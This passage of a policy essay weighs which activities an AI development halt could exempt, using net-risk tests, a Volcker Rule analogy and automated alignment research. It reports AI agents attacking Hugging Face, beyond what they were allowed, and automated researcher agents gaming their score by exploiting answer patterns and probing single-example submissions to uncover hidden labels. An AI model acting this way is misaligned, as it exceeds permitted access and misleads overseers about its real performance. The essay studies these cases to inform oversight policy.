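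IFP acknowledges that AI capabilities might improve much faster than they do today even with this plan in force. The plan therefore can't be the rule once the allowance is used up, because no added risk is acceptable then. Wider use isn't automatically exempt either, since more people using a model can raise its state hazard. But resilience work belongs on any list of candidates for exemption, because it can reduce the damage from models that a halt leaves in use, including stolen copies.

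IFP doesn't think the automation of AI research justifies reallocation yet. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to write the guidelines first, including plans for reassigning researchers and compute. This preparation would also help with a halt. If officials start debating the list of exempt activities only after the allowance runs out, state hazard accumulates while they argue, and every laboratory has an urgent reason to describe its current projects as safety work.

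One of IFP's criteria for near-term policy is that it shouldn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. Vague exemptions would fail this test, because a cautious company would stop a borderline project while a less cautious one would call it safety research and continue.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Two events led to OpenAI's pause. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Then, on 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI's internal safety policy had committed it to pausing development at that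 level.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned RL run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to test the safeguards and gather the evidence of alignment that the company wanted before starting the large run. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* reported that products, most deployment and most research also continued.

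OpenAI required stronger isolation for jobs involving Astra, and many of them had to wait until engineers had moved them into more secure environments. Engineers moved safety and alignment jobs first, but held them to the same security standard as the rest. A regulator could copy this approach by exempting an activity from a halt while still applying security rules to it.

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining from November to January. Amodei said the delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and that no incident had prompted it. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

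Anthropic had separately held back general releases of new frontier models until it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) groups these measures with the training delay, but they address different hazards. Holding back a finished model limits state hazard, while delaying pretraining postpones a step and does not affect models already in use.

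In both cases the company itself decided to pause and set the conditions for resuming. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI told the US administration about its plans voluntarily. Neither company published a numerical threshold for its safety evidence. Companies can also easily withdraw such commitments. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios notes that it rolled this back in February 2026.

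OpenAI stopped RL and Anthropic stopped pretraining, but neither announced a stop to both. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use the time and compute for later stages, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a pause that was only for show. The public statements don't show whether the pause changed Anthropic's plans, and a regulator who halted only one stage would have the same doubt about every laboratory.

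How much a pause achieves depends heavily on which work continues. Anthropic did not pause its smaller-scale research and development, and Amodei expects this work to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Lifland is less optimistic, and the AI Futures Project's model estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland suspects that this is slightly too low. The model's inputs are uncertain, but the reasoning behind the estimate is sound. If researchers keep finding better methods while one training run waits, the run starts later and produces a stronger model.

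Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a frontier model, during which it won't use the model for capability research. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this rule throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The rule covers only capability research, so safety researchers can apparently use the new model at once. In effect, the rule already exempts safety research, and it depends on Anthropic's own staff to classify their work honestly.

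### Using existing models

The permitted work in these proposals and pauses falls into four kinds: using existing models, modifying them, training new small models and training new frontier models. The case for an exemption generally weakens in that order. Using a model prolongs a hazard people already know something about. Modifying one can change its behaviour in ways nobody intended. Training a small model may produce methods that also work on large ones, and training a frontier model is what the halt is meant to prevent.

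Using existing models has the strongest case for continuing during a halt because it creates no new model, and because researchers can't study a model without running it. Stopping all use would also hurt customers more than stopping any other activity. Every proposal in the table lets customers keep using existing models, and both companies kept their products available.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI first stopped the use of existing models. The danger came from agents that could run code and reach the internet, and it would have been much the same if OpenAI had trained no new model for a year. An exemption for using existing models should therefore depend on what the models can reach. A researcher examining a model on an isolated machine has a strong claim to an exemption, much stronger than that of a team that gives thousands of agents access to the company's network, even if both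 are studying alignment.

Using a model can also contribute to the next one. The AI Futures Project points out that during a pause companies might generate training data and store it for later. They might also pay an outside firm to run their model on tasks, grade the results and return them as RL training data. The group proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outsiders or train on records of customers' use. These promises would be just as necessary in a halt with exemptions, to prevent a large jump in capabilities when it ends.

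The AI Futures Project also expects engineers to keep finding ways to run models with less computing power during a pause, which would let the same chips run more copies of a model. Under the definition of capability research used here, such work isn't exempt merely because it serves existing customers. Some of it may still deserve an exemption, for instance if it reduces the computing power needed for monitoring enough that every model in use can be monitored.

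### Modifying existing models

Engineers often have to change a dangerous model to fix it, for example by training it to refuse certain requests, be more honest about its actions or stop exploiting flaws in its instructions. If the model stays in use during the halt, a successful fix lowers state hazard immediately, so the case for allowing a narrow repair can be as strong as the case for allowing a test.

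However, the same techniques also make models more capable. RL can teach a model to write better code as well as to be honest. IFP describes one form of RL, in which software can check the model's answers, as a key driver of recent progress, and adds that outsiders know little about how far its effects extend. OpenAI's decision to pause RL suggests that the company considered this kind of modification dangerous in itself.

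A regulator also can't always separate alignment training from capability training within a run. OpenAI now applies its alignment techniques at more stages of training, while the model is also learning to do its tasks. A company could truthfully say that a run includes important alignment work even if most of the run improves capabilities. An exemption should cover only the training needed for the repair, with tests before and after to show whether the model has become more capable at anything else.

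A compute threshold has to specify which training it counts. Counting all the training a model has ever received would rule out even a small safety fix to a model already above the limit. Counting each run separately would let a company split a major upgrade into many small runs. A separate limit on how much each model can be modified in total during the halt would avoid both problems, although the right limit would depend on how much capability a given amount of RL can add.

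The case for modifying a model during a halt is weaker if the company could withdraw it instead. A company can switch off an experimental model that only employees use and fix the fault after the halt. But when hospitals and power companies rely on a model, a fault may be too dangerous to leave alone, and switching the model off may be too disruptive.

### Training small models

New small models are usually less dangerous than the models already in use, so training one adds very little direct risk. Researchers can also use them for experiments that would be reckless or expensive on frontier models. OpenAI kept its smaller runs going so that problems with its safeguards would show up before the largest run began.

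The main risk of exempting small-model training is indirect. Laboratories normally try new training methods on small models before using them on large ones, so the exemption could preserve much of their ordinary capability research. Amodei's remark about making up lost time confirms that smaller-scale work can partly replace a delayed frontier run. Small-model training therefore comes after the use of existing frontier models on the list, even though small models are much less dangerous.

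Whether training a new model should rank below modifying an existing one depends on the project. Suppose one team wants to train a small model with a deliberate flaw, to check whether a new test detects it, and another wants to run several months of RL on a frontier model to make it "more reliable". The small-model project has the better claim to an exemption. Its model can do little harm and the project tests a way to detect flaws, whereas the RL project could produce a significantly stronger agent.

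Purpose also affects the choice of threshold. Scher and colleagues don't require approval for runs below 10^22 FLOP, which is practical for a worldwide agreement that has to cover universities and small companies. Frontier laboratories, however, have the chips to use whatever their small experiments discover. During a halt, a regulator could reasonably require these laboratories to register small runs that other organisations would not have to register, and limit the combined compute of those runs so that thousands of small experiments don't add up to a normal research programme.

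Specialised models may warrant fewer restrictions. A model that only predicts protein shapes can't take over AI research, so it falls outside a halt on general-purpose frontier models, however much it cost to train. It can still be dual-use, which is a reason to assess its biological risks separately.

### Training new frontier models

Training a new frontier model has the weakest case for exemption because it brings back step hazard. Developers can offer a safety reason for almost any such training run, since a stronger model might find security holes, monitor other models better or speed up alignment research. All these benefits depend on the new model behaving well, which nobody can test before it exists. If the developer is wrong, it has taken the risk and may also have created a model worth stealing.

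Competition from rivals doesn't justify most exemptions. Even if another country is about to build an equally strong model, a developer's training run reduces risk only if the resulting model would protect people from the rival's. The rival's progress could instead be a reason to end the halt or change the allowance.

The ordinary ranking might fail in one case, when a new model replaces a more dangerous one without being more capable. The AI Futures Project gives the example of companies coordinating to use algorithms that are ten times less efficient but safer. A model built this way could need a frontier-sized training run, which Scher and colleagues' threshold would forbid even though it might not advance capabilities. A rule based on risk could allow the run.

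Suppose the existing model has a state hazard of 0.2 percent a month, and a safer replacement would halve it. If the halt lasts 12 months and training takes four, the replacement is in use for eight months and avoids about 0.8 percentage points of risk. Training it during the halt is worthwhile only if training and testing add less risk than that. This example uses invented figures and assumes that the company withdraws the old model completely. If customers keep using the old model alongside the new one, or thieves already have a copy, the benefit shrinks and may disappear.

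A regulator who let a developer train a new model to replace an existing one would have to set a capability ceiling before training began, stop the run if tests showed the model had passed it, and allow the new model's release only if the old one was withdrawn. The developer would also have to show that repairing the old model wouldn't work nearly as well, since a repair needs far less training and avoids most of the danger of a new run.

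## Writing a test for net risk reduction

A regulator can use a ranking of activities to decide where to be strict, but not to settle a particular application. For that, the regulator has to compare two futures, one in which the project goes ahead and one in which it doesn't:

net effect = total catastrophic risk with the activity − total catastrophic risk under the baseline

The baseline is what would happen if the regulator refused the application. An activity's net effect is the risk if it goes ahead minus the risk under the baseline, and the activity is net risk-reducing if that difference is below zero. Both risks are probabilities, so the difference is in percentage points.

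In a hypothetical example, the models in use during a halt carry a residual hazard of 0.2 percent a month, and a laboratory applies to run a project that would halve this hazard for 24 months.

| Effect of the invented project | Change in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Halves the hazard (24 months × 0.1) | −2.4 |
| Risk of running the project | +0.5 |
| Capability spillover | +1.0 |
| Net effect | −0.9 |

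Adding up the months slightly overstates the saving, which is 2.3 points with compounding, but the error is small compared with the uncertainty in the other figures. Spillover is the extra risk from models that become stronger because of what the project discovers. It is probably the hardest of the three entries to estimate, although assessors can measure part of it by testing models. The project fails the test if spillover exceeds 1.9 points.

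### Choices the drafter has to make

The baseline usually includes some activity. If the regulator refuses, the laboratory may leave its chips idle, or it may use them to serve customers and, as in Gan's model, keep learning more slowly. An application should get credit only for learning beyond this baseline. If ordinary work would have halved the hazard after 12 months anyway, the invented project reduces risk by 1.2 points instead of 2.4, and its net effect becomes +0.3.

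Applicants have an incentive to make the baseline look dangerous. A laboratory might argue that its proposed training run is safer than the one it would otherwise carry out, or that a refusal would drive its researchers to a less careful rival. The drafter can rule out the first argument by specifying that the baseline assumes the applicant obeys the halt. Otherwise a laboratory could get an exemption by threatening to do something worse. The second argument might be true, so the regulator should consider it, but only with evidence that the rival exists and is hiring.

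The baseline also depends on whether the models would stay in use. If the regulator would otherwise order their withdrawal, most of the hazard would disappear even without the project, so the project would reduce risk very little. The regulator therefore has to decide about withdrawal before judging the project.

The time horizon alone can determine whether a project passes. The hypothetical project adds 1.5 points of risk and removes 0.1 points a month, so it takes 15 months to break even. It fails with a 12-month horizon and passes with a 24-month one. The test needs to count harms over the same horizon as benefits, even if a drafter chooses a very long one to be fair to research, because capability gains last too.

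A short horizon may also miss the most dangerous period. On Gan's full-speed path, three quarters of the cumulative hazard comes in the last 3 of the 18 months. Gan assumes the danger is over at the end of that path and stops counting there, so a drafter who doubts this would need a longer horizon.

The definition refers to total risk because a project can change the risk from other companies' models as well as the applicant's. If all the spillover from the project went to rival companies, a laboratory that counted only the risk from its own models would report a net effect of −1.9 instead of the true figure of −0.9. The AI Futures Project acknowledges a similar gap in its proposal to assess companies one at a time, because such assessments can miss the danger that competitors will steal a model or train their own models on its outputs. Counting total risk helps the applicant when published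 results make everyone's models safer.

For side effects, a drafter can start from a formula in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), a guide for machine learning researchers. The paper writes risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where the multiplication signs mean only that the three interact. For example, running a dangerous model for an experiment raises exposure, and publishing a method of attack raises vulnerability. Some effects are less direct. The paper mentions the worry that safety work creates a false sense of security, so that companies release models earlier. An assessor would include that effect in the calculation if there were reason to expect it.

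The test should not count ordinary benefits, such as a possible cure for a disease. If the regulator subtracted the value of these benefits from the risk, a sufficiently useful product could justify any danger.

The applicant should bear the burden of proof because it knows far more about the project and controls the records. A mistaken refusal is also easier to correct than a mistaken approval, because the laboratory can apply again. But refusals and delays have drawbacks too. If the hazard exists only for a limited time, each month the regulator spends deciding on the invented project loses 0.1 points of protection, so the regulator should also have a deadline.

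The government can place the burden of proof on applicants without accepting their numbers. The AI Futures Project suggests that several outside assessors, with the same access as employees, estimate risk for its proposed cap. The government would average their estimates, keeping each assessor's weight the same for every company. That makes it harder for a company to pick a friendly assessor, though companies would still put pressure on all of them.

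Finally, the drafter has to decide how certain the regulator must be that a project will reduce net risk. The loosest standard requires only a best estimate that it will. Gan's standard is very strict and counts a promise as a guarantee only if it holds at every level of research productivity the regulator can't rule out. The invented project has to deliver at least 63 percent of the promised protection to offset the risk it adds (1.5 divided by 2.4), so under Gan's standard the regulator would approve it only after ruling out any lower percentage. Few projects could meet that standard today, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard.

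### Testing by purpose

The easiest test to write is one based on the work's purpose. Under *Article 2 Scope*, the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, doesn't apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other parts of the article in July 2026 but left this exemption unchanged. The exemption determines whether the Act's duties apply to a system, a much smaller question than whether dangerous research may continue during a halt, but its wording is an obvious model for a drafter.

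Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues for a narrow reading because "sole" excludes a system that also has another use, and because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates them by scale and purpose. In that regulation, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to full-scale production.

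Applied to AI, this test would exempt interpretability research and the training of "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it. It would not exempt work to make better use of chips. Both results are close to what a regulator would want in a halt. But Pistillo also counts reinforcement learning that patches vulnerabilities in existing systems as product research. Because such patches improve a product, a halt that copied this test would forbid some of the repairs that lower state hazard fastest.

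The test also permits genuinely scientific research that is dangerous. Pistillo points out that it is unclear how much general knowledge from research will be used to train later models. An AI system might devise a new learning method in a purely scientific project, and its developer might then use that method to build the next generation of models. A project's size is also an unreliable sign of whether it is pure science, since the Large Hadron Collider is both pure science and enormous.

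Purpose is also easy to rearrange on paper. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, note that the AI Act's exemption doesn't clearly exclude commercial research, and describe how a firm could move work into a research division while knowing that some of the results would probably leak into products. Their scenarios are mostly predictions, because the Act is too new to have produced much evidence, but other fields have older cases, including Japan's scientific whaling. Such attempts can fail. In US patent law, several defendants tried to pass off money-making activities as experimental use and lost in court. The temptation would be stronger in a halt, because a laboratory that escaped it could keep developing when others couldn't. A firm that escapes the AI Act saves only compliance costs, which Yew and colleagues put at up to 17 percent of development costs.

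### Testing by list

A regulator could instead publish a list of exempt activities, such as interpretability, security patches and testing on isolated machines. Laboratories would know before the halt began which work they could continue, and inspectors could check what they saw against the list. This is probably the best approach for routine, low-risk work, since it avoids a hearing for every security patch.

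An activity's name is a poor guide to its effect. Hendrycks and Mazeika give the example of truthfulness, which some researchers treat as a safety goal. One way to make a model more truthful is to make it more accurate, which improves its general capabilities. They recommend working on honesty and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) instead. A list that included "truthfulness research" would cover work on accuracy as well as work on honesty and calibration.

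Lists also go out of date, and people work around them. Yew and colleagues recount that after the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to create crops that had similar qualities but fell outside the rules. A list of AI techniques would go out of date even faster, because the techniques change within months. Entries with conditions, such as a limit on compute or a ban on internet access, would last longer than names alone.

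### Testing by estimated effect

Assessors can use the definition of net effect as the test and estimate each of its terms. Unlike a test based on purpose or a list, this lets them reject a well-meant project that does more harm than good. They can also approve an unusual project that isn't on any list, such as a repair to a commercial product.

The test depends entirely on the estimates, however. If the residual hazard in the invented example were 0.02 percent a month instead of 0.2, halving it would save only 0.24 points, and the project would add a net 1.26 points of risk. A regulator can reduce this problem by setting one official hazard estimate for all applications, so that applicants can't choose their own, but an error in that estimate would bias every decision in the same direction.

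The AI Futures Project adds that this kind of regime is more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government than a limit on compute, which applies to every company equally. An official who disliked a laboratory could refuse its applications and justify the refusal with a subjective estimate. Published reasons and a right of appeal would help, but the estimate would be just as subjective.

### Testing safety progress against capability progress

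Hendrycks and Mazeika propose measuring how much a method improves a safety metric, such as a model's ability to detect unusual inputs, and how much it improves general capability, such as accuracy in recognising images. Under their test, the work is worthwhile if it improves the balance between the two.

They measure both because general improvements in a model often raise its safety scores on their own. When they plotted image-recognition models by accuracy and by ability to detect anomalies, the two tended to rise together. But some methods improved detection without much gain in accuracy, and these made models safer than they would have been by default. The test is therefore good at identifying work that raises safety scores mainly by improving general capabilities.

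However, a project can improve the balance and still raise total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a method raises a model's safety score from 50 to 60 and its capability score from 100 to 110. The ratio of safety to capability improves from 0.50 to 0.55. Now suppose that ten more points of safety cut the monthly hazard by a quarter, while ten more points of capability increase it by half. A hazard of 0.2 percent becomes

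0.2 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 0.225 percent

The project has passed the test but made the model more dangerous. A given change in test scores doesn't correspond to a fixed change in risk, and the relationship can shift as models approach some dangerous ability. The ratio also leaves out the danger of the experiments themselves. For example, OpenAI's agents could have attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation that didn't change their capability at all.

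Hendrycks and Mazeika recognise much of this. They write that improving a safety metric doesn't necessarily improve overall safety, and they advise more cautious researchers to avoid capability gains altogether. They also assumed ordinary conditions, arguing that safety researchers had no need to advance capabilities because the rest of the field would do it anyway. In a halt the rest of the field has stopped, so any spillover is progress that would not otherwise have happened yet. The cautious version, which requires capability to stay roughly where it was, suits a halt much better than the ratio.

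The next table applies all four tests to some invented applications. The list in this comparison names alignment, interpretability and testing, without conditions.

| Application | Purpose | List | Estimated effect | Safety relative to capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small model with a deliberate flaw, to check a detection method | Passes | Passes | Probably passes | Passes |
| Patch a security flaw in a model that hospitals use | Fails, as product research | Fails, unless someone adds repairs | Passes if the patch is narrow | Passes if capability barely changes |
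| Interpretability research that reveals a much cheaper way to train models | Passes | Passes | Probably fails | Passes if the safety score rises enough |
| Test agents that have open internet access | Passes | Passes | Probably fails | Passes, since capability doesn't change |

Only the estimated-effect test gives a sensible answer in every row of the table, so it should decide the difficult cases. The other tests are easier to apply and can support it. A list with conditions can clear routine activities, and a measured limit on capability gains can stop a project whose spillover estimate turns out to be wrong. Purpose is most useful as a ground for refusal. If internal documents show that a laboratory wants a project for its next product, the regulator has good reason to distrust the rest of the application.

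### Why an estimate just below zero is not enough

Because estimates contain errors, a regulator who approves every project estimated to reduce net risk will approve a disproportionate number whose estimates were too favourable. Bidders in auctions have the same problem, since the winner is often the one who most overestimated the prize. The regulator can correct for this by combining each estimate with what is known about similar applications.

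Suppose that the true effects of applications follow a bell curve around an average, and that the estimation errors follow a separate bell curve around zero. The expected effect of an application is then a weighted average:

expected effect = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × average effect of similar applications

*w* = variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of errors)

Variance measures spread. When estimates are precise, *w* is close to 1 and the regulator can mostly rely on them. As errors grow, *w* falls toward 0 and the estimate adds little to what the regulator would have assumed without it.

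Suppose a typical application would add 0.5 points of risk, which is plausible if many laboratories apply with projects that are unlikely to qualify. Suppose also that true effects and errors vary equally, so that *w* is 0.5. If a project's estimated effect is −0.4 points, its expected effect is 0.5 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.5, or +0.05. Projects with this estimate appear to lower risk but on average raise it slightly. A regulator who approved 20 of them would expect to add one point of risk.

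Setting the expected effect to zero gives the safety margin, meaning how far below zero an estimate has to be:

margin = average effect of similar applications × (variance of errors / variance of true effects)

Here the margin is 0.5 points. The project from the first example, with its estimate of −0.9, passes and has an expected effect of −0.2. But with the margin, it fails once spillover exceeds 1.4 points instead of 1.9.

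An expected effect below zero still allows a large chance of harm. If true effects typically differ from their average by 1 point (one standard deviation), there is about a 39 percent chance that this project raises risk. A regulator could demand more certainty, but the price rises quickly:

| Typical size of errors, compared with the variation in true effects | Estimate needed for an expected effect below zero | Estimate needed for a 90 percent chance of lowering risk |
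|---|---|---|
| Half as large | −0.13 | −0.84 |
| Equal | −0.5 | −2.3 |
| Twice as large | −2.0 | −7.7 |

The invented project removes only 2.4 points of risk before counting its side effects. If estimation errors are as large as the variation in true effects, it can reach 90 percent certainty of a net reduction only if its side effects total less than about 0.1 points. If errors are twice as large, it can't qualify even with no side effects. With estimates that poor, a 90 percent rule would block all but the most valuable projects, even with the exemption. It seems more sensible to keep the high standard for irreversible steps, such as publishing a powerful method, and to use the ordinary margin for work the regulator can interrupt.

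A regulator can't observe how past projects changed the chance of catastrophe, so the formula's 0.5-point average would have to start as a judgment. The size of the errors is a little easier to study. Several assessors could estimate the same application without seeing one another's figures. Their disagreement would give only a minimum for the size of the errors, because it would not reveal mistakes they all share. If company pressure makes every estimate 0.3 points too favourable, for example, the margin has to grow by 0.3 points.

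The regulator should also calculate the margin separately for each class of project, since small projects have small estimation errors as well as small benefits. A week of testing on an isolated machine might prevent 0.02 points of risk and add almost none, but a single margin of 0.5 points for all projects would always exclude it.

### The hedging exemption in the Volcker Rule

Bank regulators have had to write an exemption with the same structure. The Volcker Rule, part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, bars American banks from trading for their own profit but exempts hedges that reduce risk. A hedge is a trade that offsets a risk the bank already has. For instance, a bank that has lent money to an airline can buy a contract that pays out if the airline defaults. The same contract can be a hedge or a bet, depending on what else the bank holds, and the exemption gives banks an incentive to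 describe bets as hedges.

The version regulators proposed in October 2011 was fairly permissive. According to Financial Advisor, it would have allowed a bank to hedge a whole portfolio of risks across several trading desks, and the hedge would have needed only a "reasonable" correlation with the risk. A bank could also have hedged a risk it didn't have yet but was "highly likely" to face.

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives, which are contracts linked to the chance that companies default. The bank had described these large positions, known as the London Whale trades, as a hedge for the rest of its business. A US Senate subcommittee found that the bank had neither documented which holdings the trades protected nor tested how well they worked. By early 2012 its London traders were selling more protection against defaults than they were buying, which added to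 the bank's exposure to failing companies.

If traders call a trade a hedge but nobody has written down which loss it is supposed to offset, it is almost impossible to show that it has stopped offsetting that loss, and the traders can keep enlarging it.

Regulators tightened the exemption in the final rule of December 2013. *Volcker rule offers good news and bad on hedging*, a report in the trade publication Risk, said that banks could no longer engage in "portfolio hedging" but could still hedge risks "on a portfolio basis", and called the distinction awkward. The regulation itself is clearer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Proprietary Trading* (2017), which contains the 2013 wording, required each hedge to reduce "one or more specific, identifiable risks" arising from identified holdings. When first made, a hedge could not create any significant new risk unless the bank hedged that too.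 Banks had to analyse how closely the hedge tracked the risk and show that it "demonstrably reduces" that risk. They also had to adjust their hedges as conditions changed, so Treasury & Risk (2013) described the duty to demonstrate a link to specific risks as ongoing.

Banks also could not pay hedging staff in a way that rewarded forbidden trading. When one desk hedged another desk's risk, it had to record the risk and the strategy at the time of the trade and keep the record for five years. Even exempt trading, including hedging, was forbidden if it threatened the safety of the bank or the financial stability of the United States.

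In 2019 regulators relaxed the exemption. The current text, in eCFR's *Permitted risk-mitigating hedging activities*, no longer requires correlation analysis or a demonstrable reduction in risk. At the outset, a hedge must be "designed to reduce or otherwise significantly mitigate" the risk. Banks with significant trading operations must do analysis and testing to ensure that their methods can reasonably be expected to work, but they can skip the special records for instruments on a pre-approved list if they stay within pre-approved limits. Other banks no longer need the formal testing programme. Every bank's hedges must still address a specific, identifiable risk.

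That requirement is the part most worth copying for an AI halt. Claiming that "this project will make AI safer" is like claiming to hedge the whole portfolio. An applicant should have to name the models and the hazard, for example that a certain model sometimes hides its mistakes from the people checking its work. The applicant should then explain how the project would reduce that hazard and what measurement would show that the project had failed.

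The 2019 changes are a less suitable model. A bank can check a hedge against market prices every day, so its accounts soon reveal a bad design. An AI regulator has no such check, and applicants can much more easily claim that their work is well designed than show that it has reduced risk. A halt therefore needs the stricter 2013 wording more than banking does, although applicants could usually show only that some related measurement had improved.

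Hendrycks and Mazeika raise a reasonable objection to requiring researchers to link their work directly to one kind of failure: accidents in complex systems often have many indirect causes, such as a poor safety culture or operators who ignore frequent alarms. Basic research may also protect against failures nobody has identified yet. The drafter can meet part of this objection by accepting indirect causes, as long as the applicant names one and explains how it contributes to the danger. For research at too early a stage to name even an indirect cause, a small fixed amount of compute would be safer than a looser test, because the regulator would know in advance the most compute that people could misuse.

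### Possible wording

An exemption built from these elements might have five conditions:

1. The applicant identifies the models and the hazard that the activity would reduce, explains how, and chooses a measurement that could show failure.
2. Independent assessors estimate total catastrophic risk with the activity and under the baseline. They include risk from every developer, use the same horizon for benefits and harms, and assume that the applicant otherwise obeys the halt.
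3. The estimated net effect is below zero by at least the margin for that class of activity.
4. The activity stays within fixed limits on the direct risk of running it and on any gain in capability, however large its expected benefit.
5. The approval expires after a set period unless the applicant shows that the estimate still holds.

The fourth condition serves the same purpose as the Volcker Rule's backstop. Without it, a laboratory could justify an extremely dangerous experiment by promising an even larger benefit, and that benefit is usually the least certain number in the application.

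## Judging applications for alignment research

Applications for alignment research will often satisfy the first condition above, because the researchers can name a model and a hazard. The fourth condition, which limits any gain in capability, will cause more trouble, because an AI system that does what people want is usually more useful as well as safer. To apply this condition, a regulator has to know how alignment research makes models more capable, and roughly by how much.

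### How alignment research raises capability

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a model's answers, developers train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the second rates highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method to get AI systems to follow human intentions. Companies now use it to turn raw text predictors into chatbots that people pay for.

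People disagree about whether this was progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) presents both sides. Defenders say that alignment concerns only how well people can direct a model, not what the model can do. Critics reply that people prefer clever answers, so training on their preferences also rewards cleverness. In the paper's data, models' scores on tests of human preference mostly followed their general capability, and some of the best models without chat training beat many chat models on one of these tests. This shows that capability raises preference scores, but not that feedback training creates capability. Defenders can also argue that companies would soon have found another way to make models follow instructions.

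A regulator doesn't have to settle this dispute. Training that makes a model's existing abilities easier to use can raise state hazard even if it teaches the model nothing new, because criminals can use those abilities more easily too.

Alignment research can advance capabilities more directly by improving reward signals. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that are too hard for people to check. If they find a reliable way to grade long proofs or large programs, a company can use it to catch a model that cheats. The company can also use those grades as rewards to train a model to be better at mathematics or programming. Once models outperform their human graders, further capability training may require better grading.

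Interpretability can also improve training. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, for example to detect whether the model represents a statement as true. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe AI agents that used a probe to decide which of a weak teacher's unreliable labels to trust when training a model. Combined with a search over the model's parameters, the method closed 93 percent of the gap between the teacher's performance and the model's performance when trained on correct labels.

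A company can reuse its safety tests as training tasks. A test of whether an agent can break into a network needs realistic tasks, somewhere safe to run them and a program that grades the result. Reinforcement learning needs the same things, so once the company has built the test, it can start rewarding the agent for success. Wen and colleagues point out that full logs of automated research, including the failures, are also directly useful for training future automated researchers.

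Finally, AI agents that do alignment research can also do capability research. IFP cites the experiment by Wen and colleagues and another in which Anthropic's models, given a fixed amount of time, beat people at speeding up the training of AI models. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems reproduced research results about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and scored nearly perfectly on the same benchmark fifteen months later. A company that has built agents, tools and a shared codebase for alignment work could switch them to capability work by changing the agents' instructions.

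### Nine automated researchers

The experiment by Wen and colleagues is the best evidence so far on what such agents can contribute. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. In the experiment, the teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student had 4 billion.

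Each method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the teacher's performance and that of a student trained on correct labels. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and closed 23 percent of the gap. The agents closed 97 percent within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents. They could invent new methods, while the people tuned existing ones. They could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, which in effect let them practise on the test.

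The agents' methods worked less reliably outside the chat data on which they were developed. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that when the human team tried two of the methods on new subjects, the better one recovered 94 percent of the gap in mathematics and 47 percent in coding, while the other recovered 75 percent in mathematics and made coding performance worse. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training systems, produced no significant improvement. Anthropic's summary describes the method in that trial as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one that had recovered 78 percent of the gap, so Anthropic may not have tested the agents' best method at full scale.

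The agents also gamed the score. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. In coding, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some changed their prediction for a single example and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers had predicted none of this. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

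The result gives a regulator a reason to exempt some automated research, because agents can do a great deal of measurable work cheaply and refusing all of it would waste much of a halt. At the experiment's cost of $22 an hour, $1 million buys about 45,000 agent-hours, or roughly 23 years of full-time work by one person. However, the agents excelled at raising a score, and much of capability research requires the same skill. The score measured how accurately a model judged chat answers, mathematics and code, so a method that worked at full scale would probably have improved capabilities too.

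If a regulator accepts automated alignment research, it should exempt particular projects, never a team of agents as a whole. An approval could name the research question, the models the agents may train and the maximum number of agent-hours. Someone outside the project should hold the grading program and a final test the agents have never seen, and people should read the winning methods as well as the scores. Anthropic chose this problem because it has a single objective measure of success, which most alignment problems lack. Without such a measure, people have to judge the work themselves, so the approval should allow only as many agent-hours as they can keep up with.

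### How closely safety tests follow capability

Every applicant has to choose a measurement that could show the work has failed. General capability improvements often raise safety scores without any safety work, so a company can present them as safety results, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

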